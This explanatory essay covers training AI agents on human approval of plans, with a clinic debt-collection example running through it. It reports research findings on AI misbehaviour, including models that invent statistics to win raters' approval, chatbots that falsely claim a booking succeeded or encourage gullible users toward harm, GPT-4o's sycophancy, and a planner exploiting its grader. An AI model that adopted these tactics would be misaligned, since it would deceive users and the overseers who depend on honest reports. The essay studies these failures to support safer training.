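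Lindner thought this combination was less likely than the other two and had trouble thinking of realistic cases. But it may be quite common in business, where people often hire contractors for their results without asking how they get them.

The interview also covers an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. In his example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the person judging it approves because she expects the finished book to sell well. She doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI. Her approval then rewards a long-term scheme even though the training looks only one step ahead. Lindner accepted that the best-scoring strategy under MONA could be of this kind, but he argued that training is much less likely to find it, because the agent is rewarded for steps towards it only if they already look good.

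*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied what happens when approval comes from a model that learned to predict it, as it would in most real training. Heath first checked the original result against the data the MONA team released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

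Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple models, one predicting the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. The reward was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

This could mean that learned approval is safe but weak, or just that the training was too short. Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment is therefore more useful as a way to study the question than as an answer to it.

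Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025. They thought monitoring would still catch most cheating, and developers could correct it before it did serious harm. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose cheating people can't detect, or for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, and that these should be easier now that more people are building and training agents.

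### How much should a rater judge at once?

Under MONA, the developer decides what counts as a step, which could be one click, one letter or a whole day's work. The kind of cheating that MONA doesn't address can happen anywhere within a step, so a long step gives the agent more opportunity for it. But if steps are very short, the overseer may approve clicks with little idea of what they will lead to.

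Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, that single steps are easier to judge than long sequences because one step offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and has less effect on the world. A long sequence can also lead to situations unlike any that people have seen before, where their judgement is least reliable.

Lindner's rule of thumb in the interview is to choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up something people can't undo. In his example, the overseer of an agent doing research might let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. Developers would also have to test how accurately people judge work of different lengths.

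A developer can also keep the steps short but optimise over several at once, so that the reward includes the next few steps and the overseer's approval covers whatever comes after. In the camera game, optimising over more steps usually made the agent better at the task and more likely to cheat. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead before it started cheating. In real work nobody knows in advance how many steps the easiest trick needs, so the researchers advise a cautious guess.

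The clinic's manager would find the smallest step harder to judge than a larger one, because the ranking looks harmless without the letters. She needs to see at least steps two and three together, which is a good reason to treat the whole written plan as one step. A long step is also fairly safe at this stage, because nothing has happened yet when she reads the plan.

Carrying out the plan is different, because nobody can take back a letter once it is sent. The agent could send twenty letters, then stop for review before sending the rest, and it should ask separately before passing on any account.

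Letting people see a few early results before they judge a plan may be harmless. One commenter on the blog post asked whether agents trained this way would learn to please their judges without getting anything done. A reply suggested letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because that prevents silly mistakes and should be safe. At the clinic, the manager could look at the first twenty finished letters, but not the thirty-day total, before deciding whether the agent had followed the plan well.

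### The clinic's plan before and after

Suppose three developers each train the clinic's agent on the manager's ratings. The first uses only her rating of each written plan. The second waits thirty days and uses her rating of the results. The third shows her a simulated month of results before she rates the plan.

| Fault | Rating the plan in advance | Rating the real results | Rating simulated results |
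|---|---|---|---|
| The manager expects too much from final notices | Remains | Corrected | Corrected if the simulator is right about patients |
| The plan exaggerates how well it will work | Rewarded if she believes it | Corrected | Corrected, if the simulator ignores the plan's claims |
| The agent counts promises as money recovered | Gains nothing later, but she may approve it | Rewarded if she doesn't notice | Rewarded if the simulation uses the agent's own measure |
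| She turns down a good idea because it looks odd | Remains | Corrected, if somebody tries the idea | Corrected if the simulator understands the idea |
| Patients who pay by instalments go to debt collectors | Corrected if she follows a patient through the steps | Corrected after the damage | Corrected if the results mention it |
| Patients on poorer streets get harsher letters | Remains if she misses it | Remains unless the results show it | Remains unless the results show it |

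Real results are most useful for correcting the manager's beliefs about money. She may think a 10% discount for prompt payment would just cost the clinic a tenth of its income. If the clinic tries the discount and it brings in more than the final notices did, she will rate the next discount higher. An agent trained only on the ratings she gave before seeing results would have dropped the idea.

But one month's results also depend on luck. A local factory might have closed in the second week, and the manager may rate the plan lower because of it. A simulation can reduce this problem by running the same plan a hundred times and showing the average. It can also send different letters to the same imaginary patients, which the clinic can't do with real ones.

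The clinic can prevent some cheating by taking its results from records that the agent can't change. A bank statement, for example, shows only money that has arrived. But the agent could still raise the real total by bad means, such as choosing the most frightening agency, and rewarding it for money in the bank gives it a reason to do so. The manager would therefore still have to judge the methods separately and in advance.

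By default, none of the three gives the manager a good chance of noticing the use of postcodes. A results sheet could reveal it by showing how many final notices went to each district, and a simulation could do so by following one family who have always paid on time and now get seven days to find £400. Either might persuade her more than the words "inferred from their postcode" did, but somebody would have to think of asking for that detail.

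## What happens when an agent is optimised for approval of its plans?

If the clinic's manager overlooks the postcodes in one plan, the damage is limited to that month's letters, but if a developer trains the agent on thousands of ratings like hers, the agent learns to write whatever raters approve, including what they approve by mistake. The best evidence of the effect comes from studies of language models that answered questions and talked to users. Nobody in these studies was rating plans, so they can only suggest what would happen with plans.

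### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A model that learns from human approval might get better at its task, or it might only get better at looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.)

In the reading task, a small language model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit requests and compare two models' answers.

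In the programming task, another small model wrote code. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the code, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

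| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

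Approval rose in every case, but the models got hardly any better at the tasks. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. People also hadn't stopped trying, since they used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

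Training made the reading model better at defending wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, and people noticed the switch. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more plausible. When it argued that a shift to open-access journals would bring publishers more money, it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the person judging it wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

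The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

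The reading results are better evidence about human approval than the programming results, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests encourages it to write programs that pass easy tests. The models were also small, and people with an hour for each answer might have caught more mistakes, but a busy manager is unlikely to spend an hour on a plan. An agent trained on her approval could learn to add invented figures, such as "72% of patients pay within a week of a final notice", and she would have no quick way to check them.

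### Learning which users are easy to please

Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost them nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They used simulated users, because training a chatbot on real people's reactions in the situations they tested could have harmed those people.

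The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Another copy of the same model usually played the user and supplied the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the thumbs up and thumbs down it had received.

| The user | What tended to earn good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
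| Wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because simulated users enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

This took only a few rounds of training, and it also happened with other models, the largest of them about three times the size.

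The booking assistant is the closest of the four to an agent, because it used a tool and the user couldn't see what the tool did. Once the clinic's agent starts sending letters, the manager can't see what it does either. If an email bounces and she tends to mark down reports that mention failures, training on her reactions teaches the agent to leave the failure out of its report.

Most people wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first situation with a mix of users, only some of whom would. Even when those users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It recognised them from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The researchers report that it still learned to treat them differently when the descriptions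 contained no such hint.

This makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are easy to please, a developer who reads 20 conversations at random has about a two in three chance of seeing none of them. At that percentage, the trained chatbot also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the chatbot look better on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, however, the chatbot trained this way stopped lying about the booking but discouraged the user from travelling in ways that are harder to object to, such as mentioning the weather in New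 York.

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately before it answered. The chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This suggests that when an agent shows users a log of its reasoning along with a plan, the log can sound caring even when the plan is harmful. The log may also not reflect how the model reached its answer.

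The results apply to real people only if enough of them give feedback like the simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking set-up was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such people would be enough to produce the same behaviour. That seems plausible for the booking task, since anyone who can't see the error might reward a false success. They also point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. The clinic's agent may have worked with the same manager for a year, so it could have much more information to adapt to.

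### When OpenAI withdrew an update

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025).

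The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. But OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment would be.

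OpenAI released the update after its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it relied on the users' reactions. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so asking users for approval again was a poor way to check it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems like this even when the numbers look good.

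### Picking the best-rated of many plans

High ratings can become misleading even if the agent learns no tricks for getting them. If it writes many plans and uses the one with the highest rating, the rater will tend to have overestimated that plan.

Suppose that each plan has a true value, and that:

rating = true value + error

Suppose also that true value and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Given two plans at random, this rater would pick the better one 75% of the time, far more often than Planorama's users did. The table shows the average result when the agent uses the plan she rates highest.

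| Plans considered | Rating of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if one plan in 1,000 fools the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | about 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | about 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | about 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 1.1 |

This paragraph covers every column but the last. On average, half of the winner's rating is true value and half is error, because the two vary by the same amount. The rater overestimates the winner by about 1.77 with 100 plans and by about 2.72 with 10,000. Her overestimate grows with the number of plans, but the plans she gets also improve. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimiser's curse.

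A rater who knows about the curse can correct for it by halving every rating. This gives her an accurate forecast, which helps her decide whether to use any plan at all, but it doesn't change which plan ranks first.

A worse rater gains much less from a longer list. A perfect rater would choose a plan with a true value of 2.51 from 100 plans and 3.85 from 10,000. A rater who picks the better of two plans 54% of the time, as the majority did in Planorama, would get 0.31 and 0.48. This rater still gains something, as long as her errors follow a bell curve.

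The last column shows what can happen when they don't. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a feature, such as a beautifully worded promise, that makes the rater add ten points but doesn't make the plan any better or worse. A batch of 100 plans usually contains no such plan, but a batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them almost always wins. The clinic would then do better to choose from 100 plans than from 10,000. (The slight rise at the bottom of the column comes from choosing the best of those ten.) If the feature also did three points of harm that the rater didn't notice, the winner of 10,000 would have a true value of about −1.9, much worse than a plan picked at random.

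Errors are heavy-tailed if huge ones are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, a plan rated 20 is probably an ordinary one with an enormous error in its rating, because hardly any plan could be that good. Under fairly mild conditions, as the agent considers more plans, the true value of the top-rated plan falls back towards the average, and the benefit of choosing by rating disappears.

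Reinforcement learning also pushes the agent towards whatever gets high ratings, though it doesn't draw 10,000 plans and keep one. In the Atari experiment with a frozen reward model, the agent may have found large errors in the reward model to exploit. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model limits how hard an agent can search, but the agent misses some good plans as a result.

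### The approval-directed agent

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that approval might nevertheless be a safer basis for an agent than a goal. His essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent usually relies on its estimate of what she would say. It can estimate what she would say if she had hours to think, or had assistants and powerful computers to help her. While the clinic's manager is at lunch, the agent could therefore apply its estimate of her most careful judgement to each of several hundred letters.

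Christiano accepts that this limits what the agent can do. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if other moves would win. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so whichever is the weaker judge limits the agent's performance.

In return, Christiano expects design mistakes to do less damage. If a developer gives an agent the goal of recovering as much money as possible and forgets to mention complaints, the agent has a reason to hide complaints from the manager, who might stop it if she knew. If the agent is instead approval-directed and the manager judges its actions carelessly, he thinks it would just do sloppy work. She would soon notice, because the agent would have no separate goal to protect and would hide the problem only if she approved of hiding it.

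This is an advantage, but it depends on the careless manager not approving concealment by accident. She might well approve "keep the monthly report short", which would leave out the complaints. After training on imperfect judgements, the language models in the reading study became more persuasive, not lackadaisical. They weren't approval-directed agents in Christiano's sense, since nobody had built them to predict what a person would think after long reflection, but the result shows how far actual training can be from his description.

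The overseer also has to scale her ratings properly. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead gives waiting a score close to 1, say 0.995, because it does little harm and avoids a disaster, the agent waits. The clinic's manager would likewise have to give a high rating to checking a disputed bill, even when the bill turns out to be right.

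Christiano saw the danger that an agent might look for actions that the overseer would overrate. He proposed applying the overseer's approval to the agent's thinking as well as its actions. She wouldn't approve of a search for her blind spots, so the agent wouldn't carry one out. However, he considered it an open question, probably the most important one, whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like this without some part of it pursuing its own goals.

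In a later essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano describes how to train such an agent. The agent usually just acts, but occasionally it sends a description of its proposed action to a person, who scores it with help from other AI systems, including one that earns points for challenging bad proposals. MONA, which rewards an agent for approval of a single step, works on a similar principle. Christiano still worries that more capable systems will find unintended ways to win approval. Another AI system could rebut a false claim in a proposal, but it might be too late to counter a threat to the person or an attack on her computer.

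### An agent that aims at high marks

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designs of this kind have a flaw that a better overseer can't fix. The flaw, which he calls grader-optimisation, arises when one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent's only aim is to find the plans with the highest grades.

His standard example is an agent that is meant to make diamonds. A grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the developer succeeds completely in making the agent aim for high grades. The agent is then aiming for high predictions rather than for diamonds. The plans with the highest predictions will include some whose output the grader overestimates, and the agent has an incentive to look for them.

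To explain the difference, Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could give him either of two motives.

"Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. He uses a mental model of her to score each plan and picks the one with the highest score. "Value-child" just wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher. His model of her now gives slightly higher scores to plans that involve spending time near the teacher, so he does a little less work and goes to the gym more. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that writing some strange sequence of symbols on a blackboard makes the model return a score of ten million. He would then have no reason to do his homework instead of writing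 those symbols. Value-child also makes mistakes, but he has no interest in finding plans that his mother would misjudge.

People often grade plans without being grader-optimisers. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have a good day. They would be a grader-optimiser only if they aimed to find the plan that sounded most fun, however the day turned out.

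Turner also distinguishes between an agent that aims at high grades and one whose developer used grades to train it. Rewards change how an agent thinks, but they don't necessarily make it care about rewards. In the experiments with language models, for example, the reading model that invented statistics might have been trying to win approval, or it might just have picked up a habit that had earned rewards, and the study can't show which. Similarly, an agent trained on the manager's ratings could end up aiming at her approval, at money for the clinic or at plans with a reassuring tone, and its ordinary plans might look the same in all three cases.

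Training on plan feedback could therefore lead to grader-optimisation, but doesn't have to. Turner thinks that if it did, improving the grader wouldn't be enough. He informally estimates a chance of about 95% that people will fail to train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

One reply is that judging a plan is easier than writing one, so the grader should be able to judge the agent's plans correctly. Leike and colleagues rely on a similar assumption about outcomes. Turner answers that the assumption fails if the agent knows how the grader works and writes plans to exploit it. Finding a fault in an honest plan may be easier than writing the plan, but it can be much harder when the agent has hidden the fault from that particular grader.

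The severity of the problem depends on how much freedom the agent has. Turner thinks it should be mild if the agent picks from a short list of actions, but serious if an action can be as detailed as three paragraphs of English, which is about the length of a written plan for collecting the clinic's debts. But his strongest warnings concern an agent that is much more intelligent than people and searches an enormous number of plans. If an agent drafts three plans from ordinary habits and shows the manager its favourite, her errors have far fewer chances to affect the outcome.

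### Can developers give an agent good values instead?

Turner advises giving up on agents that aim at evaluations and trying to build ones like value-child instead. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied in the comments that this approach has its own risks.

Nearly all the proposals that Shah thinks might help rely on people for information about what is good, and that information can be distorted on its way into the agent. The mother might produce an "almost-value-child" who values difficult challenges instead of education, and who therefore signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Similarly, a developer who tries to make an agent value diamonds might accidentally reward it for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. Shah objects that Turner described in detail the risk that an agent aiming at approval may trick its evaluator, but left out the risk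 that an agent with values of its own may have the wrong ones, so Turner hadn't shown which approach is safer.

Turner replied that the two kinds of agent don't need the same degree of perfection. An agent that values diamonds can misjudge a plan, but it would rather not, so it has a reason to check its own work. An agent that aims at high grades has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. Small imperfections in an agent's values might therefore do little harm, whereas one large error in a grader could ruin the result if the agent searches widely. Turner also pointed out that making an agent value diamonds, if it works, is enough to get diamonds, while making it value grades also requires a grader that is very hard to fool.

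In an exchange with another commenter, Shah argued that the two problems may have the same cause. To give an agent the right values, a developer has to reward the right plans during training and notice when a plan succeeds for the wrong reason. A developer who could do that reliably would also have a good grader. The other commenter thought that people might instead learn to inspect an agent's reasoning directly and use what they found to shape its values. By the end they largely agreed that the choice wasn't obvious. The commenter still found agents with their own values more promising. If he had to choose, Shah leaned towards agents that aim at evaluations, because people often don't know in advance what they want an agent to value.

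Shah's objection is strong in the clinic's case. If the developer wants the agent to value fairness but trains it on the ratings of a manager who has never noticed the postcodes, the agent may learn a kind of fairness that allows treating patients differently by postcode. It would pursue this sincerely and have no reason to deceive her, but patients on poorer streets would still get the harsher letters.

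Turner's argument matters more as agents get better at finding plans. A manager who misjudges one plan in 1,000 will rarely see such a plan if the agent proposes what a sensible office worker might, but she will see them regularly if the agent is searching for them. Turner objects to the search itself, so his argument would apply even to a manager whose judgement was excellent by ordinary standards.

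### Approval now and approval later

"Approval" of a plan can mean what the manager thinks of it now, or how she will feel about it after the agent has carried it out. Abram Demski drew this distinction in a 2018 essay, which Steven Byrnes revisits in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026).

Demski starts with a simpler problem, in which an agent has a built-in formula for scoring outcomes and aims to make the formula produce high numbers. The agent's best plan may be to rewrite the formula. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an electric wire stimulated the brain's pleasure centres. The solution is to have the agent score its plans with its current formula. Rewriting the formula earns no points under the current one, so that plan gets a low score.

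The same solution might work when a person does the scoring. An agent that aims to win the manager's future approval can get it by deceiving her. If it instead used her present judgement, it would have to ask what she thinks of the plan to deceive her, and she would reject it.

Suppose the agent is considering whether to count promised instalments as money recovered.

| What the agent aims for | How it assesses the plan | Result |
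|---|---|---|
| The manager's approval after thirty days | She will see a larger total and be pleased | It counts the promises |
| The manager's approval now | She would object to a total that misleads her | It counts only money received |

This is more demanding than asking the manager to rate a written plan in advance, when she judges the words the agent chose to show her. In Demski's version, the agent has to consult her judgement of what it really intends to do, including any plan to leave something out of the description. If it was thinking of replacing "inferred from their postcode" with "by likelihood of paying" so that she wouldn't notice, it would have to ask what she would think of that.

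Demski's solution doesn't remove Turner's objection. Evaluation-child consults a model of his mother's present judgement, without tampering with her or waiting to see how she reacts, and he goes wrong because he searches for plans that the model misjudges. Using present judgement removes the agent's reason to change the manager's mind later, but the agent can still win approval by exploiting the mistakes she would make today. And if she honestly thinks that postcodes are a sensible way to sort patients, the agent will go on using them.

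### Pride as a model for agents

Byrnes wants to keep the idea of an approval-directed agent but rejects the main method Christiano proposed for building one, iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" in Byrnes's title). This method trains a series of stronger AI systems with help from weaker ones, and Byrnes doubts it would work well enough. He thinks human pride shows how an approval-directed agent could work.

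His example is a man who takes pride in being honest because someone he greatly admires values honesty. The man would love to have that person's approval, and he could easily get it by pretending to be more honest than he is. But as soon as he considers this trick, he imagines how his hero would react to it, and the idea becomes unpleasant. The imagined hero judges the plan while the man is still thinking about it, which protects the real hero from deception.

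Byrnes hypothesises that people have an inborn drive behind this, which he calls "Approval Reward". It gives them a small burst of pleasure when they think of themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would approve of. He hopes that developers could build something similar into a future AI system that learns and plans as a brain does, but he hasn't built such a system himself.

The example does show that a capable mind can choose its actions partly by imagining another person's present judgement. But Byrnes notes that the man might deceive his hero anyway if other motives outweighed his pride. His pride also depends on what he believes his hero values, which may differ from what the hero really values.

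Byrnes leaves open two problems that Demski had raised. The first is that no real person could judge all the agent's plans. A person considers several plans every second, and an agent doing years of work might need billions or trillions of judgements. It would therefore have to rely on a learned model of the person, whose judgements may differ from hers.

Developers already face a version of this, because a reward model is a simple stand-in for its raters. The clinic's reward model might have been trained on the manager's hurried approvals, and it might also be out of date. If a newspaper article about unfair debt collection changed her mind in March, a model trained in January would still approve the use of postcodes. One commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a related worry, that when people are guided by the imagined approval of their heroes, nothing corrects that imagined approval if it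 drifts away from what is good.

The second problem is that the person may not understand the plan. Byrnes's example is an AI system that is inventing advanced nanotechnology and considers trying "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. If the supervisor has no idea what that means, a stand-in for her can't determine whether it is worth trying. If the agent rejects everything she wouldn't understand, it becomes much less useful. If it goes ahead anyway, her judgement no longer controls it.

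Another commenter suggested rewarding the agent for explaining unfamiliar ideas until the simulated person could follow them and repeat the experiments. That might help when she can check the explanation against a result, but otherwise it has the same problem as the reading study, in which training on people's judgements of arguments made wrong arguments more convincing.

Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either problem. When he asks whether his comparison with pride leads all the way to safe and beneficial AI, he answers, "I don't know!"

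## What makes people's judgements of plans more reliable?

An agent trained on approval learns its raters' mistakes, so helping raters make fewer mistakes can improve the agent. The right help depends on the mistake. A checklist would help the clinic's manager if she had never thought to ask whether the plan treats patients equally, but it would do little if the agent had described the ranking as "likelihood of paying", because she could tick the box for equal treatment and sincerely believe it was true.

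### Scoring a plan against a rubric

A rubric is a list of specific criteria that a good plan should meet. The rater decides on each criterion separately, and the plan's score is the share it meets. This makes it harder to forget a criterion or to give a plan high marks because it reads well. A short rubric for the clinic might look like this:

| Criterion | Postcode plan |
|---|---|
| Contacts every patient before passing on a debt | Met |
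| Leaves time for a telephone call before involving debt collectors | Met |
| Offers instalments to anyone who needs them | Not met |
| Never sends collectors after patients who are paying as agreed | Not met |
| Treats patients with the same debt and payment record alike | Not met |

The plan scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4, and the developer can see which faults cost it the other three points.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this kind of score to train a language model to write research plans. Experts' time is expensive, so they got their rubrics from published papers:

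1. A language model read a paper and described up to three research problems that its authors had faced, with 15 criteria for a valid plan to solve each one.
2. Another model cut each list to ten criteria and picked the best problem from the paper.
3. The model in training saw the problem, but not the criteria, and wrote a plan of up to 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plan with the criteria in front of it. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific, keeping costs down and raising no ethical issues.
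5. Reinforcement learning rewarded the planner for the share of criteria it met, with a penalty for exceeding the word limit.

The grader was no more capable than the planner at the start, but grading a plan was easier than writing one because the grader had a list drawn from work researchers had already finished.

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans by the original and trained models for 100 research problems. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original's. They also tended to find its plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements. But they found the trained model's plan clearer to execute in only 43.7% of judgements and more feasible in 36.4%.

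The experts predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better results in 73.4% of comparisons, but nobody carried out any of the plans. In Si and colleagues' study, such predictions barely matched the actual results. Rubric training produced plans that experts preferred, which is useful for a scientist who wants a draft to work from, but those plans may not work better.

The planner also began to exploit its grader. After about 120 rounds of training, the grader's scores kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising. The plans had gained superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to overrate them. It also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while the stronger model rated them as less and less so. Goel and colleagues therefore used the planner from round 100. A second grader can catch this problem only if it doesn't share the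 first one's weaknesses.

A rubric can also omit something important. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, but that doesn't show whether the lists were complete. If the clinic's agent offered everyone instalments and kept collectors away from patients who were paying, it would score 0.8 even if it chose the tone of each letter by postcode, and it would score 1 if the rubric left out equal treatment. Equal treatment would therefore work better as a minimum standard than as one point out of five.

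Raters can also be too generous. The experts tended to mark a criterion as met if a plan addressed it at all. A manager who did that might give the plan credit for equal treatment because one sentence promised it.

### AI critics

An AI critic can list a plan's possible faults before a person rates it. This should help most with faults that people miss on their own but recognise once the critic points them out.

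In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether a language model's criticisms help people find faults in summaries. They had people write some deliberately misleading summaries, so that the faults were known. People who saw eight of the model's criticisms found the planted fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. They also rated the model's own summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 for those without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of each group's criticisms to be valid, so the help didn't just make people complain more freely.

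McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to hide bugs in programs and rate critics' reviews of the code, then used the ratings to train a model called CriticGPT. Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote more thorough reviews than those who didn't. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but caught about as many real ones. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so bugs that it missed were likely to go unnoticed.

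CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When it raised a problem, contractors who looked again lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critic, a second rater disagreed that strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had raised a problem. Convincing but false criticisms could also have lowered some ratings.

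For the clinic, a critic might write, "Two patients with the same debt get different letters because of their addresses." The manager can check that in a minute. But the critic might also wrongly claim that the clinic needs a court's permission before telephoning patients, and if the manager believed that, she would remove a good step from the plan.

### When the help misleads

More recent experiments show that a critic's verdict can harm people's judgements even when the evidence it found is useful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work. The table covers 280 hard sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the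 time.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Overall, seeing the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they were not reliably more accurate than with no help, because they accepted its mistakes. For the clinic, this suggests that the assistant should show two sample letters side by side and how patients in each district have paid in the past, without adding "This plan is fair (confidence: 90%)".

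The benefit also faded in later tests with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. People working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, since weaker raters could have dropped out, but a developer can't assume that help which worked at first will keep working.

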